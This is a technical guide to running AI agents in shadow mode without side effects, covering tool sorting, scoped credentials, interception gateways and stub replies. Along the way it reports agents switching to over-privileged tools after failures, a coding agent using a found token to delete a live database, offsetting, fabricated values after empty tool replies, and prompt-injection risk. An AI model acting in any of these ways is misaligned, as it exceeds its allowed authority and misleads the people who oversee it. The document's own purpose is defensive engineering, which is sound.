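# Building side-effect-free environments for AI agents running in shadow

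## What does it mean to run an agent without side effects?

A shadow run is a trial of an AI agent on real work in which people still do the job and the agent changes nothing. The agent receives the same cases as the staff and works out what it would do with each. A log records its choices so the company can compare them with what its staff did. Companies run agents this way before letting them alter customer records, send messages or pay money.

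An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Production means the live systems and data that customers and staff depend on. A side effect is any change a run causes outside its own records, whether in data, money, messages, quotas (limits on how many requests a company may send to a service) or people's behaviour.

### The loop, and a late parcel

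A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains how that text leads to action. The agent program sends the model a task and a list of tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as look up an order. Ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the agent program sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls, usually because it has written a final answer. Most tools run in the software of Anthropic's customer. A few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the customer usually learns of those calls only after they have finished, when it is too late to stop them.

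*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

In an invented example, an online shop uses a support agent, and a customer complains that a parcel came five days late.

| Tool call | What it needs from earlier calls | What comes back in live use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | Nothing; the complaint gives the order number | Delivery dates, payment reference, customer's email address |
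| 2. Refund 40 euros | The dates and payment reference from call 1 | A refund number, or a refusal |
| 3. Update the ticket | The refund number from call 2 | The saved ticket, now closed |
| 4. Email the customer | The address from call 1, the refund number from call 2 | Notice that the mail server accepted the message |

Every call after the first depends on what the agent has already done. The refund depends on the order, and the ticket and the email depend on both. If the payment system rejects the refund, perhaps because a colleague has already issued it, a competent agent should not close the ticket or email the customer to say the money is coming.

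In a shadow run, a member of staff handles this complaint as usual while the agent also works through it. *ConnectWise Agents Testing* (Feng, 2026) describes a similar shadow mode for zofiQ, a commercial set of agents that sort and assign tickets in the ConnectWise service-desk system. In this mode, the agents process new tickets as they arrive but don't update fields, assign tickets or add notes. A log shows which fields each agent would have changed and why.

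The word "shadow" doesn't always mean that an agent runs without side effects, though. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI*, a practitioner's blog post, uses it much as Feng does, to mean copying live requests to the new agent and suppressing the side effects. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows on the code-hosting site, calls a preview of proposed writes "staged" and uses "shadow evaluation" to mean real writes to a target outside production. A team that reads "shadow mode" in a product's manual still has to find out what the product writes and where.

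### Why a predictive model is easier

Testing a new version of a model that scores payments for fraud in shadow takes little more than a copy of the traffic. The AWS documentation page *Shadow tests* describes a service that sends each live request to both the old model and the new one, returns only the old model's answer to the application, and logs or discards the other. Withholding the new model's answer from the application is enough to prevent side effects, because the model could affect a payment only through that answer.

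Controllers trained by reinforcement learning (by trial, error and reward) can have a shadow mode that is almost as simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this mode after simulator tests and before a limited live release. The new controller logs what it would have done while the existing one acts. The book's sample code builds every observation from the live stream of measurements, so the new controller can keep running without seeing the results of the actions it proposes.

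Neither arrangement works for an agent, because its actions are part of its output. Bolin notes that the main product of a Codex run is often the code the agent has changed on the user's machine, and the closing message only reports the work. When the support agent writes "I have refunded 40 euros", the money has already moved, and deleting the sentence does not bring it back. Anyone who wants to run the agent without side effects has to step in during the run and intercept every call that would change something.

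Intercepting a call creates a new problem, because the agent needs a result to continue. If the environment holds back the refund, there is no refund number for the ticket or the email, so it has to return a made-up reply, and the agent will base its next two calls on that reply. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports that in live support work, small errors propagate through long chains of model calls and actions. A small error in a made-up reply can spread in the same way, and the log then records what the agent would do under conditions that differ from the real ones.

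A team also cannot list the calls in advance and prepare for each, so the environment has to be safe for calls that nobody foresaw. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's path can vary from one run to the next. The support agent might read the order twice, try a smaller refund after a refusal, or look up the courier's tracking page.

### The standard: as if the agent had never run

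A shadow run should leave production and the outside world in the same state as if the agent had never run, apart from the run's own logs. Let W(t) be the state of everything outside those logs at time t, and let W₀(t) be what that state would have been if nobody had started the agent. The run is free of side effects if W(t) = W₀(t) at every moment from its start.

An agent's side effects are measured against the world as it would have been without the run, rather than the world as it stood before the run. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which studies how to train agents to avoid needless disruption, compares two baselines: the starting state and the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing. These differ whenever something other than the agent changes the world. In one test environment, a restaurant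 with a conveyor belt, a hungry diner eats the sushi at the end of the belt. Measured against the starting state, the missing sushi counts as disruption, even though the agent never touched it.

Suppose an agent runs in shadow on a support desk that receives many complaints about missing sushi. During the run, a staff member refunds one of the customers and closes the ticket. This changes the database, but the agent didn't cause the change. A check that compares the database before and after the run would wrongly report that the agent had side effects.

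"Had the agent done nothing" also needs pinning down. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is switched on and only ever takes a null action. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, also describes a baseline in which nobody turns the agent on at all. For a shadow run the second is the right one, because an agent that writes nothing still sends queries, and queries use up quotas and put load on live systems. Feng explains that zofiQ's read-only agents have no shadow mode because they make no changes, which is true of the tickets and not necessarily of everything else. (Taken to the letter, the standard also counts the bill for the model. It seems reasonable to accept that, along with the logs, as the known price of the trial.)

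Nobody can observe W₀, but in a simulation it can at least be computed. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring side effects, copies the initial state and runs it forward without the agent. Even there, chance produces a range of possible outcomes, so it samples many futures with the agent and many without, and compares the two distributions. A company cannot copy its customers and rerun the same day without the agent, so it cannot establish by measurement alone that W equals W₀. It has to argue from how it built the environment, showing which routes lead from the agent to the rest of the world and what blocks each of them.

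The phrase "at every moment" also matters, because an agent can change the world and then reverse the change. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized for departing from the do-nothing world can learn to offset, or undo the effects of their own actions. In their example, a vase is about to fall off a belt. The agent lifts it off, collects its reward, and then puts it back to break, so that the world again matches the one without the agent. A support agent that refunds 40 euros at ten o'clock and reverses the refund at five past has done something similar. The account balance is right at the end of the day, but the customer has seen the money arrive and leave, and may already have called about it. A check of the final balance would miss this, so the standard has to include what people have seen and done.

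### What falls short of it

Much of the practical work on agent safety has the more modest goal of keeping bad actions from doing much harm. A 50-euro cap on refunds is a sensible limit, but it allows the 40-euro refund. A filter for suspicious payments also allows it, because nothing about the refund is suspicious.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well such defences hold. They built 45 multi-step tasks that each ended in a policy-breaking effect when an agent ran them unguarded. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of these effects in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon, their own system, stopped all 45. Because the same team designed the tasks and the system, the perfect score matters less than why the other checks failed. Those checks had to tell harmful actions from legitimate ones, often when the evidence was spread across several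 earlier steps.

A shadow run avoids most of that judgement. The 40-euro refund must not happen, even if the customer deserves it. The remaining task is to tell a write from a read, and even this can go wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent runs what looks like a routine helper command, which silently adds data to a configuration file for SSH, the standard program for remote logins.

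Asking a person to approve actions is different from running in shadow, because an approved refund is still issued, while a shadow run should carry out no actions at all. Showing the proposal to staff can also be a side effect. Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode*, the manual for an agent that answers support emails, describes a shadow mode that sends nothing to customers. But this mode adds the agent's draft to the live ticket as a private note, which staff can copy into their reply with one click, and the new note can trigger the company's automated rules. That is a reasonable design for a drafting aid, but by the strict standard it has side effects on the ticket, the rules and the person who reads the note.

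The last of these may be the largest. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The agent favoured a randomly assigned option, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the option was random, such frequent agreement suggests that the agent influenced them. The figure may not apply to a support worker who only glances at a note, since the analysts had handed over the work. Still, a team that compares the agent's refunds with those of staff who have read its drafts is partly comparing the agent with itself.

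Undoing an action afterwards is the weakest substitute for avoiding side effects. Chen and colleagues separate local changes, such as an edited file, which a system can roll back, from external effects, which it cannot physically undo after release. The support agent's email is an external effect, because the customer will still have read it even if the agent sends a correction. Cordon therefore holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked the whole task, then releases the approved ones. A shadow run needs the same kind of queue but must never release the actions in it.

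### Where an effect can be stopped

The 40-euro refund can be stopped at five points, starting with the agent's credentials, which may give it no right to pay out money. Next, the call can be intercepted before it reaches the payment tool. The receiving system can check the request without carrying it out, the data store can apply the write to a copy, and the network can block the traffic. A control at one of these points rarely covers every tool. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex, a set of restrictions on files and network access, applies only to the command-line tool that comes with it. Tools that users add from MCP servers, separate programs that connect through a shared protocol, have to enforce their own limits.

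## Is read-only access enough?

The most direct way to keep an agent from changing anything is to give it no write access, so that it cannot issue a 40-euro refund, for example, whatever the model decides. Read-only access provides much of the protection a shadow run needs and takes little effort to set up. It still falls short because some reads have side effects, and because an agent whose first write is refused shows little of what it would have done next.

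### Sorting the tools by effect

A team first needs a list of every tool the agent can call, sorted by what each call changes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) gives a small example, in which the 69 tools in AgentDojo were sorted by hand from their descriptions. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks for testing agents. Of its tools, 44 only read the user's own data, such as mail, calendars and bank records, and 24 write or act on the outside world. The remaining tool, which fetches web pages, has its own category because the web address it requests can carry private data out.

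Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, sorts tools for agents in live use. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard* (2026), describe a control layer for the company's internal MCP servers, which supply its agents with tools. The layer holds a risk tier for each tool and can switch any tool off:

- **Read Only** covers searching issues or viewing a proposed code change.
- **Minimal Impact** covers adding a reaction or marking a notification as read.
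- **Contained Write** covers adding a comment or updating one field.
- **Critical** covers merging code, starting a production deployment or deleting records in bulk.

WriteGuard ranks tools by risk because Cloudflare wants its agents to write and needs to know which writes to watch. A shadow run only needs to separate Read Only tools from all the others, because even a tiny change can affect someone. If an agent marks a notification as read, for example, a colleague who relies on the unread count may miss the message. The middle tiers also group actions with very different consequences for a shadow run. Cloudflare's sample configuration enables an email tool and puts it in Contained Write, the same tier as a comment, even though a sent email usually can't be deleted the way a comment can.

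For the online shop, the list might look like this. The tiers are a judgement, and another team could place the refund lower.

| Tool | What a call changes | Nearest WriteGuard tier | In shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | Nothing in the order; uses up some of the request quota | Read Only | Allow |
| Open the customer's message | May mark it as read | Minimal Impact | Allow only if the unread flag stays as it was |
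| Look up the courier's tracking page | Sends the parcel number to the courier | Read Only | Allow for the courier's address alone |
| Update the ticket | The ticket, and any automated rule that reacts to it | Contained Write | Block |
| Email the customer | What the customer knows and expects | Contained Write | Block |
| Refund 40 euros | Money | Critical | Block |
| Hand the case to a colleague | A person's work queue | Contained Write | Block |

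Searching tool names for suspicious words will not produce such a list. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that used verbs, labels and descriptions to find destructive tools in the code of MCP servers. They call a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. When they listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones.

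Language models that read the code did better. Two of them agreed 89% of the time on whether a tool was destructive. Human annotators then checked 60 tools, and every disagreement with the models was over a harmless or reversible action that the models had called destructive. The sample is small, but for a shadow run this is the right kind of error. A team could reasonably let a model sort the tools first, then check the ones it marked as reads, where a mistake would let a write through.

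A further check is to run the tools. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a "read purity" test of 42 read tools in two simulated workplaces, which required the stored data to be byte-for-byte identical after the reads. All 42 passed. Such a test detects a read that writes to the data store, but not a used-up quota or a request to somebody else's server.

### What a label is worth

Tool authors can do some of this sorting themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets them attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. "readOnlyHint" means that the tool does not modify its environment, and "destructiveHint" means that its changes may destroy something. The other two mark tools that are safe to call twice and tools that deal with outside parties. The maintainers at Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that the defaults are pessimistic, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool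 can make destructive changes.

For a shadow run, "destructiveHint" is the wrong label to rely on. The standard contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a tool that adds a note to a ticket can correctly be marked as non-destructive, even though the note is a side effect. Only "readOnlyHint" addresses whether the tool writes at all.

Even that label is only a statement by the tool's author, and nothing checks it when the tool runs. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that a server labeled read-only can still delete files. A label can also be wrong by mistake. A later version of an order-lookup tool might start recording who viewed each order, and the author might forget to change the label.

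Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers in the protocol's public directory and found that 58.8% had none. Each server labelled either all of its tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools and found only 26% unlabelled, but 45% of the sample came from one publisher that fills in every label on every tool. Without that publisher, 47% had no labels. Only 3.1% of all the tools surveyed were labelled as destructive, so a team that blocked just those would block very little.

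Programs that run agents mostly ignore the labels too. In 39 of the 41 that Yao and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive did not affect whether the program prompted for approval. A cautious team can assume that an unlabeled tool writes data, and check the code of any tool labeled read-only.

### Reads that change something

Some reads change the system they read from. Opening a message may clear its unread flag, and a lookup may add a line to a "last viewed by" history that staff use. These effects are easy to find by doing the read by hand and checking the record afterwards.

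Other reads interfere with people's work. If the ticket service accepts 100 requests a minute from the shop, the shadow agent's lookups count towards that limit, and the service may reject a staff member's request as a result. Agents make this worse than ordinary software would, because they may read the same order several times. A separate quota for the shadow run prevents this, if the service offers one. A heavy query can also slow down a live database for everybody. In the widely used PostgreSQL database, even a plain query places a light lock on the tables it reads. If the query runs for ten minutes, a colleague who tries to add a column to one of those tables may have to wait that long, and new queries on the table queue behind the change. A time limit on the agent's queries limits these delays.

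Databases can also store small programs, called functions, that a query can call. By default, PostgreSQL lets every user call a new function, and a function's owner can make it run with the owner's rights. A query that appears only to read data can then change a table the agent has no right to change. The team should list the functions that write data, then withdraw the agent's right to call them.

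Opening a web page can also have side effects. Browsers fetch pages with a type of request that web standards class as "safe", meaning that it should only retrieve something. But a guide to web requests published by O'Reilly warns that this is not guaranteed, because it depends on each site's developers. Many links in ordinary email confirm a booking, accept an invitation or end a subscription. If the customer forwards the courier's message and the agent opens a link in it to learn more, the agent may reschedule the delivery.

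A read can also leak information. To look up a parcel, the agent sends the courier a parcel number, which is harmless. A general web tool would let it send anything, including the customer's name and home address in a search. The Model Context Protocol post describes this danger using programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to communicate with the outside. A model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those an attacker hid in a message. The support agent already has the first two elements, because it reads private orders and complaints that anyone can write. A general web tool would add the third, even if all the agent's tools were read-only. Limiting the tool to the courier's web address removes most of the risk.

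### Where the limit can sit

An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not issue refunds", is the weakest limit, because the model may not follow it. Anthropic reports that the automatic mode of its coding agent Claude Code catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run, and argues that protection in the model can never be complete, so it cannot be the only safeguard. The instruction also spoils the trial, because the team wants to see how the agent decides whether to issue a refund, and an agent told not to may never consider it.

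A wrapper (code around the tool) can refuse a call without the model's cooperation. When an agent calls a tool that Cloudflare has switched off, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's own code starts and records the attempt. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that Cloudflare did not want to rely on settings in each employee's agent program, because those settings behave differently across programs and employees can disable them.

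Switching off a whole tool is fairly easy. Making a tool read-only is much harder if it accepts any database query, because the wrapper has to determine from the text of each query whether it would change something. AWS's PostgreSQL connector for agents is one such tool. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from 4 September, reports that the connector's read-only filter was incomplete and could let changes to data through. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes more serious consequences in the connector's default read-only mode, where it logged in to a self-managed database with overly broad rights. Version 1.1.7 fixes both problems.

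In both bulletins, AWS says the strongest control is to have the connector log in under its own database role, an account with a fixed list of rights, so that "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". (SQL is the language of database queries.) For read-only use, the team should give this role only the rights to connect, to use the groups of tables the agent needs, and to select data from them, and should set its transactions to read-only. The connector should never log in as an administrator, because an administrator can bypass rules about who sees which rows, read stored credentials and cut off other people's sessions. AWS would keep the filter as a second barrier.

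Read-only access is easier to enforce in the database than with a query filter. A filter must predict what the database will do with a query, and it fails if its rules miss a single way to modify data. The database checks the role's rights after it has determined which table the query would change. It applies the same check however the agent connects, including through a second tool or a script the agent has written, provided that every connection uses the restricted role.

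A replica protects the database more than read-only access alone. It is a second copy that continuously receives changes from the original and accepts no other writes, so queries on it do not slow down the original or lock its tables. Its data may be a few seconds old, so the agent might miss a refund that a colleague has just issued. A replica also protects only the database, so the ticket system, the mail server and the payment provider each need their own limits.

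For services the shop does not run, the closest equivalent to a database role is the scope of an access token. A token is a string that a program presents to prove what it may do, and its scope is the list of actions it allows. The payment provider enforces the scope on its own servers, so a read-only scope, if the provider offers one, is about as strong as a database role.

Blocking network access works well for systems the agent doesn't need to reach, but poorly for separating reads from writes within one system. Many services accept both at the same web address and in the same kind of request, and encryption hides the difference from a simple network filter. If the agent must read payments from a provider that also issues refunds, blocking the provider's address to prevent refunds also stops it from reading payments.

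### Permissions that come in large pieces

Much business software does not offer the read-only permission a shadow run needs. Suppose the shop's ticket system issues only one kind of key, with all the rights of the staff member who created it. The agent needs the key to read tickets, but the same key lets it close them, so only the wrapper prevents it from doing so. Cloudflare's agents work with the permissions of the employee who runs them, which saves the company from managing a second set of accounts. In a shadow run, the same arrangement would let the agent make every write its employee can make.

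*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's authority at several levels: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the object or amount in the call, the data that comes back, and the authority it passes on to other agents. A key for "everything to do with tickets" sets almost none of these limits. Tight limits can also cause false denials, where the system refuses something the agent should have been able to do, and the paper recommends measuring them. In shadow, a false denial of a read damages the trial because the agent then decides without information it would have when live.

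Broad tokens are also dangerous when nobody meant the agent to have them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the company PocketOS. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token in a file on the user's machine and used it to call the deletion command, which nobody had asked it to do. According to heise's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS's founder said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway later recovered the database and now allows deletions through its programming interface to be undone for 48 hours.

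Abdelwahab says that a token with the right scope existed but that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. However, Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ more in where they work than in what they can do there. A token for a single project would have limited the damage to that project, though it might still have allowed the deletion. Enforcement at the resource did not prevent the deletion, because Railway's servers found the token valid. A read-only role gives no protection if the agent can find a stronger credential, so a machine used for shadow runs should hold only restricted credentials.

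### One live key among the test keys

Restricted credentials do not stay correct unless someone maintains them. *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a team the writer knows that tested an agent with copies of its database, a fake payment account and invented users. The test version of the team's email service allowed only five messages an hour, so a developer working on templates switched to the production key for an afternoon and forgot to switch back. Some weeks later, the agent rehearsed a procedure for overdue accounts and sent a payment reminder to a real former customer, who was listed in an old export in the test data. The customer replied three minutes after the run.

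Nobody outside the team can check this anecdote, but the mechanism is believable. Each tool has its own key, which can change independently of the others. The agent cannot see the difference, because the email tool has the same name and description with either key. tianpan.co concludes that a team has to establish that each tool is safe, because one tool that sends real email makes the environment unsafe even if the other nineteen are harmless.

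In the post's remedy, every tool carries a signed declaration of the environments in which it may run. The agent program won't start if a declaration doesn't match, and the key store won't release the wrong key. A regular audit compares a fingerprint of each loaded key with the list of keys that belong in that environment. The team also added a nightly check that called every tool and tracked where the calls went. In its first week, the check found two more live connections. One posted to a real alerts channel, and the other had been counting test runs in the company's business statistics.

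A shadow run needs a stricter version of this. A test environment can simply ban production keys, but a shadow agent works on real cases and so needs production keys for reading. The declaration therefore has to state what each key can do as well as where it belongs. "Production, read orders" may load, and "production, send email" may not. (Whether the resulting block holds in practice is a matter for testing.)

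### What the agent does after a refusal

If the read-only restriction works, the payment provider rejects the refund because the agent's token doesn't permit payouts. The agent may then handle the rest of the case very differently than it would have live.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) measured how much an agent can finish without writing. In simulated business applications, agents could read the customer's records and public data but could not write anything. The share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Even the largest of the five models dropped from 74.9% to 18.1%. Completion stayed at about 75% in the telecom tasks, which rarely needed a write. All five were fairly small Qwen models, but a more capable model could not have completed a booking without permission to book either.

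A shadow run can leave a task incomplete without failing, but the drop in completed tasks matters because it indicates how many ordinary tasks include a write. The logs of those tasks would contain a refusal that the live agent would never have met. Read-only access suits an agent that answers questions or looks up order status, but fewer agents now fit that description. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 public tools in which tools that modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

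An agent often tries again after a call is blocked. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, Sankar and colleagues told agents only that a call had not run, and counted 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. When the reply also included the broken rule and a hint, the agents made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions. Two attempts at the same refund in a shadow log may therefore be one decision and one retry, in which case a team that adds up the amounts will overstate what the agent would have paid.

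An agent may also give up and pass the case on. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an airline agent whose first booking attempt failed because its data was badly formatted. A policy check then blocked the retry, since the customer had confirmed only the first attempt. The agent transferred the customer to a human colleague and named the blocking rule in its summary. This is sensible in live use, but in a shadow run the transfer would put a case in one employee's queue while another was already handling it. The handover tool therefore belongs on the list of writes.

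The more worrying response is to look for another way to do the task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three tools of limited authority and three with more authority than the task needed. Any of the six could do the job, but calls to the limited tools sometimes failed with a temporary fault such as a connection error. Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of tasks while a limited one was still available. GPT-5.2 did so in less than 10%, mostly after failures. It used a more powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once calls began to fail. Agents may behave better when they read "permission denied" than when they meet a temporary fault. A team should still expect some agents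 that cannot use the refund tool to try a store credit or general payment tool, and should block those too.

Operators can try to steer how the agent responds to a missing permission. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets them specify in the agent's instructions whether it should ask the user for the permission, skip the step or keep retrying. Skipping is the best of these for a shadow run, because asking involves staff in the trial and retrying is pointless when nobody will grant the permission. But skipping still leaves a gap in the log. For the late parcel, the team would see that the agent read the order and tried to refund 40 euros, which they can compare with what the staff member paid. They would not see the ticket update or the email that the agent would have written after a successful refund.

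## How are write calls intercepted, and what does the agent get back?

An interception layer sits between the agent and its tools, and can capture the steps that are missing from the log when a call is refused. When the agent requests the 40-euro refund, the layer records the request and returns a reply without paying out any money. The reply is the hard part to design, but if it is good enough, the agent goes on to the ticket and the email, and the team sees how it would have handled the whole complaint.

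### From the call to the reply

When the support agent asks for the refund, the layer does five things:

1. It receives the name of the tool and the arguments: the order number, the amount, the currency and a reason.
2. It checks them against the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs the tool accepts. If the agent has left out the currency, it gets an error and can correct the call.
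3. It looks the tool up in the team's list of reads and writes. A read goes through to the live system. A write stops here, and so does a call to any tool that isn't on the list.
4. It records the call with its arguments and the time.
5. It sends the agent a stub reply, a made-up answer in place of the payment provider's.

The schema check keeps the trial realistic, because the live payment tool would also reject a malformed refund. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which sets out how agents on the code-hosting site request changes, requires the error message for a rejected request to give the limit, the actual value and a way to fix the problem. An agent that tries to mention 15 people in a comment learns that the maximum is ten, and can shorten its list before the layer records anything. But a schema check covers only the form of a request, so it can't detect that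 a colleague refunded the same order an hour ago.

Stopping every unlisted tool makes the trial less realistic, but the alternative is to guess what each one does. Sankar and colleagues made the same choice in their access-control system. In simulated attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped were to tools whose effects it could not model, such as shell commands, which can run almost any program.

The record should include what the agent had read as well as what it asked for. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that the state an agent sees while planning may change before its action takes effect. In their example, an agent reads that a dataset has passed its checks. A routine audit note and a failed check would both give the dataset a new version number, but only the failed check would make it unsafe to use. At the shop, a member of staff might add a note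 to the order or refund it just after the agent has read it. To judge the agent's refund fairly, the team needs the order as the agent saw it. GitHub likewise advises teams to save an agent's predictions when it makes them, rather than reconstruct them later from logs.

### Agent code, gateway or network

The simplest place for the layer is the agent's own code. docs.rs' *Crate agent_shadow_mode* documents a small Rust library that works this way. The developer wraps each real function, such as one that charges a card, and supplies a placeholder reply. In shadow mode, the wrapper records the call and returns the placeholder without running the real function. A single command turns shadow mode off, after which the same code charges the card.

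Wrapping each tool function takes minutes, but it misses any function the developer forgot to wrap and any script the agent writes and runs itself. Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, solves the first problem by replacing the one function through which the agent program calls all its tools, so new tools are intercepted without further work.

A gateway is a separate program that forwards tool calls to the tools. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes one that runs in its own container (an isolated part of the machine), starts the tool servers and is the only program that holds their credentials. At the shop, a script written by the agent could still contact the payment provider, but it couldn't issue a refund without a key. A gateway can't intercept actions that aren't tool calls, such as editing a local file, running a command or, if the network allows it, sending customer data to a website.

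The network is the last place to catch a call. A firewall applies to all traffic leaving the agent's machine, including traffic from functions that developers forgot to intercept and scripts that the agent improvises. It can block a refund request, but giving the agent a believable answer is much harder. The network layer would have to decrypt the request, work out that it is a refund and reply in the provider's exact format. A firewall also misses changes on the agent's own machine and any write to an address it allows.

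The company can't intercept calls to tools that run on the model provider's servers, wherever it places the interception layer in its own systems. The team has to switch those tools off or accept their side effects.

The gateway is the best place to intercept the support agent's calls, because the agent has few tools and all of them can go through one program. A firewall behind the gateway can then block everything else. GitHub uses a similar combination and keeps logs at both. A connection in the firewall's log with no matching tool call in the gateway's log suggests that something bypassed the gateway.

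### Five replies to the same refund

Suppose the layer has recorded the refund and now has to reply to the agent. The table lists five possible replies. The next steps it lists for the agent are a judgement about what a competent agent would probably do.

| Reply to the refund call | What the agent probably does next | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| An error: "refund failed" | Tries again, offers store credit or hands the case to a colleague | How the agent copes with a failure that may never have happened live |
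| A fixed "ok" | Closes the ticket and emails the customer, leaving out the refund number or inventing one | The order of its steps, with details missing or false |
| A schema-valid stub reply: refund number, 40 euros, "succeeded" | Closes the ticket and tells the customer the money is on its way | The whole path, provided the real refund would have succeeded |
| "Recorded, not executed" | Leaves the ticket open, or tells the customer that a refund is being processed | How the agent handles a refund that is still pending |
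| A placeholder identifier to use where the refund number belongs | Writes the ticket and the email with the placeholder in both | The whole path, with every use of the refund number marked |

An error is the right reply only when the live system would have returned one. Its wording also matters, because after a refusal the agent knows that no money has moved, whereas after a timeout the provider may have paid the refund and failed to report it. An agent that simply tries again after a timeout can carry out the same action twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that first checks whether the action has already taken effect. In a shadow run, however, this check would look up the payment in the live system and find no refund, because the layer had held it back. The agent would then request another, and the log would make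 a careful agent look as if it pays customers twice.

Small differences in wording can also change what an agent does after a timeout. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how agents use an idempotency key, a code that lets a system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The agent had a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made the right choice every time. The tasks were synthetic and came from software engineering, but the result is a good reason to copy the payment provider's real error messages word for word.

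A fixed "ok" causes a different problem: it reports success but leaves out the refund number that the agent needs for the email. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) studied what models do when a tool reports success without supplying the requested value. The study used 1,024 questions about invented company systems, forced the model to call a tool, and ensured that the tool never returned a usable answer. It counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value it had no basis for or gave a false reason for withholding one.

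Under a typical business prompt, gemini-2.5-flash gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. The share of dishonest answers was 14.0% when the tool reported "ok" but left out the necessary field, and 45.3% when it blacked out the value. These were lookups rather than writes, and newer models may do better, but an agent that has to quote a refund number after receiving only "ok" is in much the same position.

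Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which made the model state whether its lookup had succeeded before it answered. A team could add the same sentence, but would have to keep it in the live prompt too. Otherwise the team would be testing a different agent from the one it plans to use. It is easier to put a refund number in the reply the agent gets back.

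For the late parcel's refund, the layer returns a schema-valid stub reply. It copies the order number, amount and currency from the call, adds a refund number and sets the status to "succeeded". The refund number should come from a range that the payment provider never uses, so that nobody later mistakes it for a real refund. The rest of the reply, including the field names and date format, should exactly match a live one.

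The stub reply always reports success, even when the real call would fail. If a colleague has already refunded the order, the real provider would refuse a second refund, but the stub reply leads the agent to close the ticket and promise the customer money. The stub reply may also conflict with later reads. If the agent rereads the order from the live system, it will see no refund. The layer can reduce this conflict by storing its replies and adding the recorded refund to later reads of the same order. It can also catch repeated requests. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference guide for the same system, describes an optional check that drops a second issue (a tracked report of a bug or task) with the same title and immediately tells the agent. A more ambitious solution, which belongs with simulators, is to have a second model invent the replies, but small inconsistencies in them can build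 up over a long run.

The reply "Recorded, not executed" is true, but the live payment tool would never return it. The agent therefore has to decide what to do about a pending refund instead of a completed one, and it may write a more cautious email than it would in live use. The reply also tells the agent that it isn't working live, and the team cannot tell from the log how much that changed its behavior.

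For the late parcel, a schema-valid stub reply with a recognisable placeholder as the refund number is probably best. The agent gets the same kind of reply as it would live, and the team can search the ticket and the email for the placeholder. A "Recorded, not executed" reply is better when the live system also carries out its writes later.

### GitHub's safe outputs

One such system, GitHub Agentic Workflows, runs agents as automated jobs on a code repository, for example to sort incoming bug reports. The agent submits requests, which GitHub calls safe outputs, and never changes anything itself, in shadow or in live use. A separate job carries out the requests after the agent has finished.

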